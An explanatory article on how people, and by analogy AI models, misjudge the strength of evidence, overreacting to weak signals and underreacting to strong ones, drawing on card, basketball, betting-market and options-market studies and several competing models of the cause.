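# How people and AI models carry assumptions about the strength of evidence into new tasks

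## What it means to misjudge the strength of evidence

Learning from evidence requires judging both its direction, meaning whether it counts for or against a hypothesis, and its strength, meaning how far it should move belief. Direction is often easier to judge. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) give the examples that most people know a better poll raises a candidate's chances of election and a manager's praise raises an employee's chances of promotion, but not by how much. People still have to move their belief by some amount, and if the task gives little help, they have to rely on experience from elsewhere. An AI model that learned from past data is in much the same position when it is given a new task.

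### Belief on the log-odds scale

Bayes' rule is a theorem that specifies how an agent should revise a belief when evidence arrives. An agent that follows it exactly is a Bayesian. The rule is simplest when written with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 and 90% means odds of 9. To update, the agent multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

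In *Weight of Evidence*, Good illustrates this with a die. A fair die shows a six one time in six, and a certain loaded die shows it one time in three. A six is therefore twice as probable if the die is loaded, a likelihood ratio of 2. Any other face has a ratio of 4/5 and is mild evidence that the die is fair. A gambler who thought there was a 10% chance that the die was loaded (odds of 1/9) should move to odds of 2/9, or about 18%, after seeing a six.

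Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

> new log-odds = old log-odds + log likelihood ratio

The statistician Good worked on British codebreaking in the Second World War, where Alan Turing introduced scores of this kind. Their advantage was that they could be added together. In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Good writes that this requires the pieces of evidence to be independent of each other both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Changes in probability can't be added this way, and they are also a poor measure of how much evidence someone has received. A likelihood ratio of 3 is enough to move from 50% to 75%, but no finite ratio is enough to move from 75% to 100%, even though both are changes of 25 percentage points.

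A signal is one piece of evidence, such as a drawn ball or a test result. Its evidence strength is the absolute value of the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. With natural logarithms, the six has a strength of 0.69 and any other face a strength of 0.22. Many experiments use signals that have only two values and are equally reliable whichever hypothesis is true. Signal precision, the probability that the signal points to the truth, is a more intuitive measure for these signals. Dividing the precision by one minus the precision gives the likelihood ratio, so a precision of 50% means the evidence is worthless and a precision of 67% means a ratio of 2. An agent that starts at 50% and sees one such signal should assign the hypothesis it favors a probability equal to the signal's precision.

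### Two kinds of prior

"Prior" usually means the prior over hypotheses, which is what the agent believes about the question before seeing the evidence. An agent may also have a default strength, which is how strong it assumes the evidence is before looking closely at the task. People probably confuse the two because both are assumptions the agent brings to the task. On the log-odds scale, the prior over hypotheses is the agent's starting point, and the default strength sets how far the agent moves from it.

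An agent can start with the right probability but update it by the wrong amount. Suppose hypotheses A and B are equally likely, and the agent correctly starts at 50% for A. It always recognises which hypothesis a signal favours, but it treats every signal as having a likelihood ratio of 2, regardless of its actual strength. A first signal favouring A therefore always moves the agent to 67%.

| True likelihood ratio | Signal precision | True evidence strength | Correct new belief | Agent's new belief |
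| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 55% | 0.18 | 55% | 67% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.69 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 91% | 2.30 | 91% | 67% |

The agent overreacts to the weak signal, changing its belief more than Bayes' rule requires, and underreacts to the strong one. It assumes a strength of 0.69 for both, which is nearly four times the weak signal's actual strength and less than a third of the strong signal's. The agent treats signals the same way in every row, but it would seem gullible to an observer who saw only its responses to weak signals and stubborn to one who saw only its responses to strong signals.

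When there are several signals, misjudging their strength can shift a belief by more than a few percentage points. Suppose an agent starts at even odds, then sees five signals that favour the hypothesis, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and one signal against it with a ratio of 10. The correct odds are about 0.25, a belief of 20%. If the agent treats every signal as having a ratio of 2, it arrives at odds of 16, a belief of 94%.

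A wrong prior over hypotheses is a separate error, but it can look like a misjudgment of evidence strength. An agent that starts at 20% when it should start at 50%, and then correctly reads a signal with a likelihood ratio of 10, ends at 71% instead of 91%. Judged by the final answer alone, the agent underreacted, but its log-odds moved by 2.30, exactly as they should have. Augenblick and colleagues therefore compute each person's reaction from that person's own starting belief when those beliefs are recorded but may be wrong. A wrong prior adds one fixed error to the log-odds however many signals arrive, so enough good evidence will outweigh it, whereas a wrong default strength adds a new error with every signal.

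Psychologists have names for two related mistakes. Base-rate neglect is giving too little weight to the prior over hypotheses when updating. Conservatism, in its older and broader use, is giving too little weight to the evidence. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, a review of the experiments, puts both into one formula:

> new odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (old odds)^d

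For a Bayesian, c (the exponent on the likelihood ratio) and d (the exponent on the prior odds) both equal 1. Base-rate neglect means d is below 1, and conservatism means c is below 1. (Benjamin calls a c below 1 "underinference" and reserves "conservatism" for one theory of its cause.) The exponents are separate, so one person can make both mistakes at once, and in Benjamin's meta-analysis people did both on average. Someone who neglects base rates therefore doesn't necessarily overestimate the strength of new evidence.

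A person can judge the strength of evidence correctly and still reach the wrong answer by ignoring the prior odds. In the best-known example of this error, called base-rate neglect, 85% of the cabs in a city are Blue and 15% are Green, and a witness to a hit-and-run accident says that the cab was Green. Tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. The testimony has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the prior odds of Green are 15 to 85, so the probability that the cab was Green is 41%. Benjamin reports a study of high school graduates in which only about 10% came close to that figure. The most common answer, given by 36% of them, was 80%, which would be correct if the prior odds were even. Those respondents answered as if they had judged the strength of the testimony correctly but ignored the prior odds.

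Base-rate neglect can even move belief in the wrong direction (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019, *Base-Rate Neglect*). If d is one half, an agent at 90% that receives supporting evidence of ratio 1.2 falls to 78%, because underweighting the prior lowers its belief more than the evidence raises it. A wrong default strength alone can make the step far too long or too short, but it can't reverse the direction. A default strength also differs from conservatism, in which a fixed c below 1 shortens every step in proportion. The agent in the table instead has a c of 3.8 for the weak signal and 0.3 for the strong one.

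### Why an agent would have a default at all

An agent that gives every signal the same strength is an extreme case, and Augenblick and colleagues describe a more believable one. People form a rough estimate of a signal's strength, are at least partly aware that it is rough, and so settle somewhere between it and the strength they expected beforehand. If the estimates are right on average, tend to be higher for stronger signals, and are never perfect, then there is a single strength below which people overreact on average and above which they underreact. Augenblick and colleagues prove this from those modest assumptions, and then find the same pattern in people's answers. The proof assumes that people know which way a signal points. Someone who is unsure of the direction will generally be drawn towards not changing their belief at all, and so will underreact.

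Statisticians call this pulling of a noisy estimate towards an average *shrinkage*, and there is a good reason to do it. Vaeth (2026), in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, gives the textbook formula for quantities and errors that both follow bell curves:

> best guess = λ × noisy estimate + (1 − λ) × average of past cases

Here λ is the variance of the past cases divided by the sum of that variance and the estimate's error variance. If the past cases were all alike, or if the estimate is very noisy, λ is small and the average gets most of the weight.

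Some numbers show what an agent gains. Suppose that evidence in its past tasks had an average strength of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that its estimates of strength are right on average but also scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then λ is one half, and an estimate of 2.0 becomes a best guess of 1.5. Over many tasks like the old ones, taking the estimates at face value gives an average squared error of 0.25. Ignoring them and always answering 1.0 gives 0.25 as well. Shrinking halfway gives 0.125, and no other rule does better on average. (Strength cannot be negative, so a bell curve is only an approximation. Augenblick and colleagues avoid the problem by working with the logarithm of strength.)

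The benefit of shrinking depends on the new task being like the old ones. If the same agent faces a task where the true strength is 3.0, its raw estimates still centre on 3.0, but its best guesses centre on 2.0. The average squared error of those guesses rises to about 1.06, more than four times that of the raw estimates. With these numbers, shrinking improves accuracy if the true strength in the new task is within about 0.87 of the old average, and reduces it beyond that. The agent reasons as well as before, but it is correcting for a population of tasks that doesn't include this one, and the formula can't detect the mismatch.

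Vaeth proves that more noise means more shrinkage for many distributions besides bell curves, provided that the noise is symmetric and the distribution of past cases is symmetric and log-concave (roughly, one peak with tails that thin out fast). Without symmetry, the best guess can fall outside the range between the estimate and the average. The strengths of real evidence are presumably lopsided, with many weak signals and a few very strong ones, so shrinkage is better treated as a good first approximation than as a rule that always holds.

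In a language model, a default strength would most naturally form during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict its training data. Those data serve as the past cases. The model can then adapt to a new task by in-context learning, which means picking up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights (the numbers that training adjusted) stay fixed. When the model must judge how noisy the examples are from only a handful of them, it faces the same trade-off between a noisy estimate from those examples and an old average from pretraining.

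### Testing a reaction when nobody knows the true strength

An experimenter can calculate the true likelihood ratio for evidence from dice or decks of cards and compare it with an agent's reaction, but nobody can do that for a campaign speech or a referee's report. Two tests avoid this problem by using only the probabilities that an agent states over time. Both rely on the martingale property of Bayesian beliefs, which is that the average of the beliefs an agent might hold next must equal the belief it holds now. If an agent at 60% expects tomorrow's news to move it to 65% on average, it should already be at 65%.

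The predictability test in *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) checks this directly by regressing the change in belief on the current belief. For a Bayesian, the slope should be zero. The agent with the default ratio of 2 fails in either direction, depending on how strong the signals actually are. After one signal of ratio 1.2, its belief is 67%, but it will be right only 55% of the time. If someone then reveals the answer, its belief jumps to 100% or 0%, with an average of 55%. High beliefs predictably fall and low ones predictably rise, so the slope is negative. With signals of ratio 10, the average is 91%, so high beliefs predictably rise and the slope is positive.

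He and colleagues applied the test to language models that reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions and the acceptance of research papers. A separate model scored each reasoner's confidence at the beginning and end of its output. Positive slopes were widespread, meaning that models tended to move further towards whatever they had favoured at the outset, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. Steeper slopes were associated with lower accuracy on questions with known answers. A positive slope could come from a model arguing itself into its first impression or from a model updating too little on strong evidence.

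The other test compares how much a person's beliefs move with how much their uncertainty falls. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a stated probability, and uncertainty as the probability times one minus the probability. For a Bayesian, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty, whatever process generates the evidence. In the paper's example, a person watches two coin tosses and states the chance that both are heads. The person starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is tails, belief drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, belief goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the fall in uncertainty from 3/16 to 0.

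Someone's beliefs move too much if they keep changing their mind without becoming more certain, and too little if they become very certain with hardly a change. The agent with the default ratio of 2 is at 67% after one signal. If the true ratio is 1.2, its expected movement after a second signal is 0.023, and the expected fall in its uncertainty is 0.018. If the true ratio is 10, the expected movement is 0.019 and the expected fall in uncertainty is 0.047.

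The test would have missed the earlier step from 50% to 67%. Augenblick and Rabin show that the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction measures drift back towards 50%. A belief already at 50% can't drift any closer to it, so movement and uncertainty reduction are equal whatever the agent's next belief is.

Both overreaction to evidence and base-rate neglect can cause excess movement, so the test can show that an agent departs from Bayes' rule without showing which of the two priors is responsible. Careless reporting inflates movement too. Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction among more than three thousand people forecasting geopolitical events. They calculated that for careless reporting to explain this, someone with a true belief of 50% would have to give answers ranging over nearly 50 points, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole excess.

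The two tests are closely related. When beliefs show no overall trend up or down, excess movement over a single step goes with a negative slope, and insufficient movement with a positive one. Researchers can run both tests on the same record of beliefs, as *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains (2026)* does with AI agents. In either test, pooling the data can hide errors that offset each other. Augenblick and Rabin describe a case where movement and uncertainty reduction nearly balanced over the whole record, despite clear overreaction early on and clear underreaction later. An agent that assumes one default strength for all evidence will tend to produce a similar record when some of its evidence is weak and some is strong. The tests will reveal this only if the analyst separates the weak evidence from the strong before computing totals.

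## People overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence

In March 2021, Augenblick and colleagues created weak and strong evidence and recorded how 500 online participants responded to each. On each question, the computer displayed how many diamonds and spades were in a Green deck and a Purple deck of cards. It picked one of the decks with equal probability, drew a single card and showed its suit. The participant then gave the percentage chance that the card came from each deck. If diamonds make up 60% of the Purple deck and 40% of the Green deck, a diamond is a signal with a precision of 60%, and the correct answer after seeing one is a 60% chance of Purple.

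The researchers varied the mix of cards to produce 16 evidence strengths, from 0.02 (a precision of 50.5%) to 3.00 (about 95%). The decks held either 337 or 1,665 cards. Participants could easily see which deck a diamond favoured, but they had to work with fractions like 202/337 to work out by how much. Each person answered 12 of these questions. The main results come from the roughly two-thirds of the 6,000 answers in which the card was equally reliable whichever deck it came from.

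Nearly everyone moved towards the right deck, and on average people moved further when the signal was stronger, but not by enough. They treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. On average, they overreacted to signals with a precision below about 64%, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, and underreacted to signals above it.

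The overreaction to weak signals doesn't seem to come from people rounding up or disliking an answer of 50%, although rounding 50.5% to 51% would double the evidence strength. When the two decks had identical contents, so that the card meant nothing, 96% of participants answered exactly 50%. The results were also similar in a follow-up experiment where the correct starting point was one in three, which isn't a round percentage.

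### A curve for perceived strength

Augenblick and colleagues apply the shrinkage formula from the previous section to the logarithm of strength, which leads to a specific curve for these errors. Suppose that the logarithm of evidence strength in the past cases follows a bell curve with variance σ_S², and that a person's estimate of it has an error variance of σ_e². The weight that the person should give to the estimate is then

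> β = σ_S² / (σ_S² + σ_e²)

and the remaining weight, 1 − β, goes to the default strength. A weighted average of logarithms turns into a product of powers once the logarithms are undone:

> perceived strength = (default strength)^(1 − β) × (noisy estimate)^β

(This leaves out a small correction for the noise.) On average over many noisy estimates, the last term is proportional to S^β, where S is the true strength. Everything that doesn't depend on S can go into one constant, k:

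> average perceived strength = k × S^β

If k and β are both 1, the person perceives every strength correctly. If β is 0, the person gives every signal the same strength, like the agent in the previous section who always assumed a likelihood ratio of 2. If β is between 0 and 1, the person overreacts to signals below a particular strength and underreacts to signals above it. This crossing point is where k × S^β equals S, so it lies at S = k^(1/(1 − β)). In this model, the crossing point equals the default strength if β is 0 and lies above it otherwise, with a gap that shrinks as the estimates get noisier. The crossing point is therefore an upper limit for the default strength.

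The best fit to the card experiment was k = 0.88 and β = 0.76. Take a signal with a precision of 55%. Its true strength is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Raising that to the power 0.76 and multiplying by 0.88 gives 0.26, which is the strength of a signal with a precision of 56.5%. The same calculation for other signals gives:

| True precision | True strength | Perceived strength | Perceived ÷ true | Perceived precision |
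| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1.91 | 51.9% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 56.5% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.09 | 60.9% |
| 64% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 64% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 72% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.60 | 0.73 | 83% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.00 | 0.68 | 88% |

The overreaction is much smaller than the underreaction in percentage points (1.5 points at a precision of 55%, against 7 points at 90%), but it accumulates over repeated weak signals. Ten signals with a precision of 55%, all pointing the same way, justify a belief of 88%. Someone who updates on them one at a time along this curve reaches 93%.

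People also make this error when buying evidence. In another part of the experiment, participants could buy up to three signals before answering. They bought more weak signals and fewer strong ones than would have earned them the most money.

### Why earlier experiments mostly found underreaction

Benjamin's review of the experimental literature concluded that "underinference is by far the dominant direction of bias". For symmetric two-valued signals, the review covers 21 papers and about 500 experimental treatments. By Augenblick and colleagues' count, none of those papers showed people a single signal of this kind with a precision below 60%. The curve crosses from overreaction to underreaction at 64%, so nearly all of these experiments tested the range where people underreact. Where the old and new experiments overlap, their results agree. Benjamin had also noticed that underreaction got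 worse as precision rose, as one would expect if the curve is too flat.

There was already some evidence of this pattern. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, credit a 1968 experiment by Edwards with finding overreaction to very noisy signals. They also ran a version of the task with a precision of 51% and found slight but statistically clear overreaction.

Griffin and Tversky (1992) are the best-known predecessors, but they used the word "strength" differently. For them, the strength of a sample is how extreme it is, such as the proportion of red balls, and its weight is how much it should be trusted, such as the number of balls drawn. They found that people respond too much to strength in this sense and too little to weight. With symmetric signals, a Bayesian considers only the difference between the number of red balls and the number of blue balls, so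 three red and no blue are exactly as good evidence as ten red and seven blue, though the first sample looks more impressive.

Augenblick and colleagues replicated this finding. Their participants changed their beliefs less after seeing several cards than after seeing one card with the same total evidence strength, and the shortfall was about the same at every strength. This error is therefore separate from the tendency to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, and the two can work against each other. A person might overreact to each weak signal that arrives alone but underreact to several that arrive together. The calculation above, where ten weak signals lead to 93%, therefore applies only to someone who takes them one by one. Griffin and Tversky also found that people were insensitive to how well a single signal discriminates between the hypotheses, which is much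 closer to the newer result about weak and strong evidence.

Massey and Wu (2005) found that people focus on the signal and neglect the system that produced it, an error usually called system neglect. This would produce the same pattern. Suppose one machine's reports are correct 55% of the time and another's are correct 90% of the time. A person who hears "red" from either machine and gives little thought to which one it was will respond about equally to both, which is too much for the less accurate machine and too little for the more accurate one. The card experiment adds a way to measure this neglect, since β measures how much of a change in the system is reflected in people's beliefs.

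### Harder and more natural tasks

People might well judge evidence better in a setting they know than in a card problem with stated probabilities, which resembles a maths exam. In April 2024, Augenblick and colleagues therefore gave 500 American basketball fans situations from imaginary professional games. Each began with 2 minutes 40 seconds left in one of the four quarters and one team ahead by one point or five. The fans saw the true probability that each team would win. For four possessions in a row in each quarter, they then learned whether the shot went in and stated a new probability.

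A two-point basket late in a game is much stronger evidence of who will win than the same basket early on. The researchers took the correct answers from a public calculator built on past games, which they checked against versions they had built themselves. The fans knew that late baskets mattered more, but again they didn't adjust enough. They gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the correct weight and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of it, switching from overreaction to underreaction around the third quarter.

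In March 2024, another 500 people did a version of the card task with two, three or four decks, so the chance of Green before the draw was a half, a third or a quarter. This mainly tested for base-rate neglect, which can't have an effect when the odds start out even. Participants neglected base rates slightly, but accounting for this barely changed the main result.

The curve fits all of these tasks, with different numbers:

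| Task | k | β | Crossing, as a signal precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two decks, card equally reliable either way | 0.88 | 0.76 | 64% |
| Two decks, card more reliable one way than the other | 0.84 | 0.56 | 66% |
| Two to four decks, unequal starting odds | 0.89 | 0.61 | 68% |
| Basketball | 0.40 | 0.41 | about 55% |

(The basketball crossing is computed from k and β. It is a strength of 0.21.)

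β is lower in the harder tasks, which makes sense if people's estimates of strength are noisier there. The crossing is fairly stable across the card tasks but much lower in basketball, so 64% shouldn't be read as a constant of human psychology. Presumably fans have learned that most baskets decide very little and so start from a lower default. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, also propose that the default comes from experience.

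### Betting and options markets

The participants in these experiments had little at stake. In the first experiment, five out of 500 people were picked for a bonus of either $10 or $100. Perhaps people who stand to lose real money are more careful.

Augenblick and colleagues studied market prices. Nobody knows the true strength of the news that reaches a market, so they compared how much beliefs moved with how much uncertainty fell. For a Bayesian, the two should be equal on average. They used the time left before the outcome as a stand-in for evidence strength, since a day's news is usually weak evidence of where the stock market will be in three months but strong evidence of where it will be tomorrow.

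They first simulated a simple game to see what each kind of error would look like in such data. Someone who exaggerates all evidence by 20% shows too much movement throughout the game, and someone who discounts all evidence by 20% shows too little. Someone who follows the curve from the card experiment shows too much movement early and too little late.

The sports data came from Betfair, an exchange where people bet against each other during a game. The price of a bet on a team can be read as the probability that it wins. The sample has more than 5 million transactions on about 260,000 events in soccer, basketball, baseball, ice hockey and American football between 2006 and 2014. In all five sports, prices moved too much early in the game and too little towards the end. In basketball, the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to where the fans in the experiment had switched.

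The researchers then split each game into 24 periods and regressed average movement on the average fall in uncertainty. For a Bayesian, the constant is 0 and the slope is 1. The slopes ranged from 0.806 in basketball to 0.945 in ice hockey, and all the constants were positive. A typical constant was about 0.0018, which means that even in periods when there was almost nothing to learn, prices moved about as much as if a probability had risen by 3 percentage points and then fallen back by 3.

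The same test on options gave a similar result. The payout of an option on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, depends on the level of the index on a fixed date. Traders can combine options into a bet that pays $1 if the index ends up in a certain range, and the price of that bet can be read as a probability. Augenblick and colleagues used more than 4 million option prices from 1996 to 2018, covering 955 expiry dates, and looked at the last 100 trading days before each. Far from expiry, the implied probabilities kept moving back and forth even though uncertainty hardly fell. The fall in uncertainty overtook the movement only in roughly the last ten days.

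But option prices reflect attitudes to risk as well as beliefs. People value an extra dollar more in a crash than in a boom, so the price of a bet that pays out in a crash overstates how likely they think a crash is. Converting prices into beliefs with a standard model of risk aversion raised the slope from 0.68 to 0.73, still well short of 1. Dozens of other assumptions about risk made almost no difference. That's because attitudes to risk probably don't change much from day to day, so they distort the *level* of the implied probability much more than its daily changes.

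A related worry is that all market prices reflect the trader who is just willing to buy or sell, and that they can react more to news than individual beliefs do. If that distortion stays about the same throughout a game, it could make prices seem to move too much overall, but it wouldn't make them switch from moving too much to moving too little.

A more serious limitation is that base-rate neglect can also cause excess movement, so it may account for some of the early excess, though it doesn't easily explain the shortfall at the end. The markets are good evidence that the pattern persists when stakes are high, but weaker evidence that misjudged strength causes it. The experiments are more informative about the cause.

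### Noisy perception of strength

Augenblick and colleagues favour the explanation that people make a rough estimate of a signal's strength and shade it towards a default strength. In an older account, noise makes people shade towards not updating at all. That account predicts underreaction to every signal when the odds start out even, so it can't explain why people overreact to weak ones.

If noise causes both errors, people with noisier estimates should make them more, and they do. The pattern was stronger in people whose reactions varied more from question to question, and in people who did worse on a short test of whether they check their intuitive answers. It was also stronger in the early rounds, before people had practised. People who said they were less certain of their answers also seemed to show it more, but that estimate is imprecise.

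In one version of the theory, the logarithm of a signal's strength is the average of several equally important components, and β is the share of them that a person notices. On this reading, the participants in the first card task noticed about three-quarters of the components, and the basketball fans noticed about two-fifths. A signal with more components to keep track of should therefore produce a flatter curve.

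This explanation is distinctive in attributing both errors to a single source, imprecise estimates of how strong the evidence is. Anything that makes those estimates more precise should therefore reduce both overreaction to weak signals and underreaction to strong ones.

### Simplification of complex problems

Ba and colleagues think that noise explains only part of the pattern. In their experiments, 3,856 people saw a ball drawn from one of several bags of red and blue balls, and stated how likely it was that the ball came from each bag. With two bags, people underreacted at nearly every precision between 60% and 90%, as in most earlier work. With three bags, they overreacted at every precision tested, and they overreacted even more with four, five and eleven.

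(With more than two bags, a single likelihood ratio no longer describes the evidence. Ba and colleagues instead compared how far a person's answers moved the expected share of red balls with how far they should have moved it. "Precision" here refers to the bags with the most lopsided contents.)

One explanation is that people can't keep many possibilities in mind, so they focus on the one that the evidence brings to mind most readily. When they see a red ball, they think of the bag with the most red balls and give it too much probability. Noise in their thinking then pulls all the probabilities back towards being equal. With two bags, the noise tends to have the larger effect and people underreact, but with more bags, the focus on one bag tends to outweigh the noise and they overreact.

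With two equally likely bags, the model multiplies the evidence strength by 1 + θ to account for attention, which gives a first probability. The final answer is λ times that probability plus (1 − λ) times 50%. Ba and colleagues estimate θ at 0.85 and λ at 0.70. A signal with a precision of 55% then leads to a belief of 56%, and one with a precision of 90% leads to 84%, both very close to the power-law curve. But with these values the model changes from overreaction to underreaction at a precision near 80%, while their participants with two bags underreacted at most precisions well below that. So a single pair of values doesn't seem to fit both simple and complex problems.

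The evidence for attention comes more from the problems with many bags. On a scale where 0 is no better than Bayes' rule and 1 is as good as any model could be, a model with noise alone scored 1.00 with two bags but only 0.36 in the more complex problems. Adding attention raised the score in the complex problems to 0.92.

Ba and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly, in problems with five bags. When people had to click on a bag before entering a probability for it, they were three times as likely to start with the bag that best matched the ball as with any other. In another version, the contents of each bag stayed hidden until the person clicked on it, so the colour of the ball couldn't guide attention. Although the evidence and the number of bags were the same, people switched from overreacting to underreacting, and did so in all of the five-bag problems.

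Unlike noisy perception of strength, this explanation predicts that adding distinct possibilities will increase overreaction even if the most extreme bags stay the same, and that one error can change without the other. The clicking task supports the second prediction. Having to click used up attention and raised the estimate of θ from 0.99 to 1.26, while λ hardly changed.

The finding that people overreact less to stronger evidence holds in more settings than the finding that they underreact to strong evidence. In problems with several bags, people overreacted most to the weakest signals. With five bags, the excess movement in their beliefs, as a share of the correct movement, was 56 percentage points smaller at a precision of 90% than at 60%, but people still overreacted at 90%.

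Whether people overreact or underreact also depends on the question they are answering. *The Inference‐Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026) reports that people underreact to signals when they infer a hidden state, but overreact to the same signals when they forecast a future outcome. The paper attributes this largely to people using different mental shortcuts for the two questions. A single default strength for the signal can't explain the difference, because the signal is the same in both cases.

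### Partial trust

The third possibility is that people perceive the stated strength perfectly well and don't quite believe it. In the model of Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, a person is told how often each signal occurs under each hypothesis, but gives this description a trust of only τ. The rest of the weight goes to some other description that the person has in mind. The person then applies Bayes' rule to the mixture:

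> believed probability of the signal = τ × stated probability + (1 − τ) × default probability

When a signal is equally reliable either way, the believed precision is therefore an average of the stated precision and a default precision. If the default is 64% and points the same way as the stated signal, the person overreacts to signals with a stated precision below 64% and underreacts to those above it, as in the card experiment. If the default description is pure noise, the person underreacts to every informative signal.

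The model fits less well for weak signals. With a default of 64% and a trust of 0.74, it matches the curve's answer of 83% at a precision of 90%. At a precision of 50.5%, though, the same person would answer 54%, treating the signal as about eight times as strong as it is. Participants in the card experiment treated the weakest signals as a little more than twice as strong as they were. Letting trust vary with the stated precision could improve the fit, but Noor and Yang hold it fixed.

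What partial trust predicts, and the other two explanations don't, is that the *rarity* of a signal should matter even when its likelihood ratio stays the same. Suppose that the hypotheses are equally likely, the person's trust is 0.8, and the default description gives the signal a 50% chance under both of them. Compare two signals that each have a stated likelihood ratio of 2, so that the correct belief is 67%:

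| Stated chance of the signal (if true / if false) | Believed chance | Believed likelihood ratio | New belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% / 30% | 58% / 34% | 1.71 | 63% |
| 6% / 3% | 14.8% / 12.4% | 1.19 | 54% |

The rare signal barely moves the person, because something so improbable under the stated description suggests that the description is wrong. Noor and Yang give the example of a text message asking for money, apparently from a sibling who hardly ever texts. The message might be good evidence of need if it is genuine, but its oddness makes a scam more plausible. (The effect can also go the other way, if an unusual message suggests an emergency.)

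Some evidence supports this. Noor and Yang cite two experiments. In Saeed (2026), people updated less on average when the signal was rarer under both hypotheses, with the starting odds and the likelihood ratio held fixed. In Hu (2026), 95% of participants behaved as if they weren't completely confident in the description they were given. The main card experiment couldn't have detected a rarity effect because diamonds and spades were equally likely overall.

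Distrust probably isn't the whole explanation. The basketball fans had the flattest curve, even though nobody told them how strong a basket was as evidence, so they had no stated strength to doubt.

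## Where people's defaults come from and when they carry over

In the card experiments, people's answers leaned towards a moderate strength, but the answers can't show where people had learned to assume this. No one controlled which games the basketball fans had watched before, either. To observe carry-over directly, an experimenter has to give people some experience, change the task, and see what they still do in the old way. Few studies do this. More often, researchers change how people think about a task just before they answer, or work backwards from the answers to the assumption that would explain them. These methods can show that people have a default, but not whether they learned it elsewhere.

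### A default for each feature of a problem

Bastianello and Imas think people have a default for each feature of a problem, including the strength of the evidence. They set out the model in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (2025), an earlier version of their 2026 paper.

Their example is a firm whose monthly profits fluctuate around a long-run average, which is higher for good firms than for bad ones. Two features matter most. Persistence (ρ) is the share of any gap between profits and the average that remains a month later. The shock is the part of this month's profit that nobody could have predicted, in standard deviations. Someone who sees the latest profit might have to infer whether the firm is good or bad, or to forecast next month's profit. In a simple case, the correct reactions are:

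> inference: log likelihood ratio = (1 − ρ) × shock + (1 − ρ)² / 2
>
> forecasting: change in forecast = ρ × shock

(The inference formula applies when the two averages are one standard deviation apart, and it measures the shock against what a good firm would have earned. The forecasting formula leaves out anything the shock reveals about the average.)

If profits are very persistent, this month's figure is weak evidence about the average because it mostly repeats last month's. But a shock to profits will last, so it should change the forecast a lot.

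In the model, people perceive each feature as a blend:

> perceived feature = α × true feature + (1 − α) × default for that feature

This is the shrinkage formula again, applied to the features that determine the strength of evidence. The weight α depends on how much the person attends to the feature. People's attention is limited, and they give more of it to features that matter more, vary more or are easier to process.

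The default is a weighted average of the similar problems a person remembers. Cases count for more if they are more typical of this kind of problem than of other kinds. Suppose someone remembers ten forecasting problems, six with a persistence of 0.9 and four with 0.1. The plain average is 0.58. If only 30% of problems of other kinds have the high value and 70% have the low one, the simplest version of this weighting gives a default of 0.77. So a default that comes entirely from experience can still exaggerate that experience.

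Bastianello and Imas tested the model on participants they recruited online, who received $5 and could earn a $10 bonus. Each participant answered 12 rounds of either inference or forecasting questions. Persistence was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and shocks ranged from 0.2 to 2 standard deviations. The researchers' estimates were:

| Task | Default persistence | Attention to persistence | Attention to shock size |
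| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Forecasting | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In both tasks the default shock was a medium one. If that means one standard deviation, the formulas give these reactions to a medium shock:

| True persistence | Inference: correct | Inference: perceived | Forecasting: correct | Forecasting: perceived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
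| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The inference columns show a person who neglects a single feature, treating every level of persistence as 0.6. The person therefore sees the evidence as equally strong in every row, underestimating the strong evidence in the first and greatly overestimating the weak evidence in the last. In forecasting, the weak evidence is in the first row, and the person overreacts to it almost sixfold.

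The table also suggests why people would mostly underreact when they infer and overreact when they forecast. *The Inference‐Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* attributes this gap to different mental shortcuts. On this account, people start from a different default for each question and don't adjust either one enough.

Neglecting two features can produce a different pattern. A forecaster might perceive a persistence of 0.58 when it is 0.1, and also judge the shock to be closer to one standard deviation than it is. A shock of 0.5 should then raise the forecast by 0.05 but raises it by 0.35, and a shock of 2 should raise it by 0.20 but raises it by 1.04. The forecaster overreacts to both, and the excess is larger for the stronger signal (0.84 against 0.30), although it is smaller as a multiple of the correct change. The cause is too little sensitivity to persistence, but an observer might conclude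 that the forecaster is too sensitive to news. Participants' answers showed this reversal too, so people may have a default even when the usual pattern is absent.

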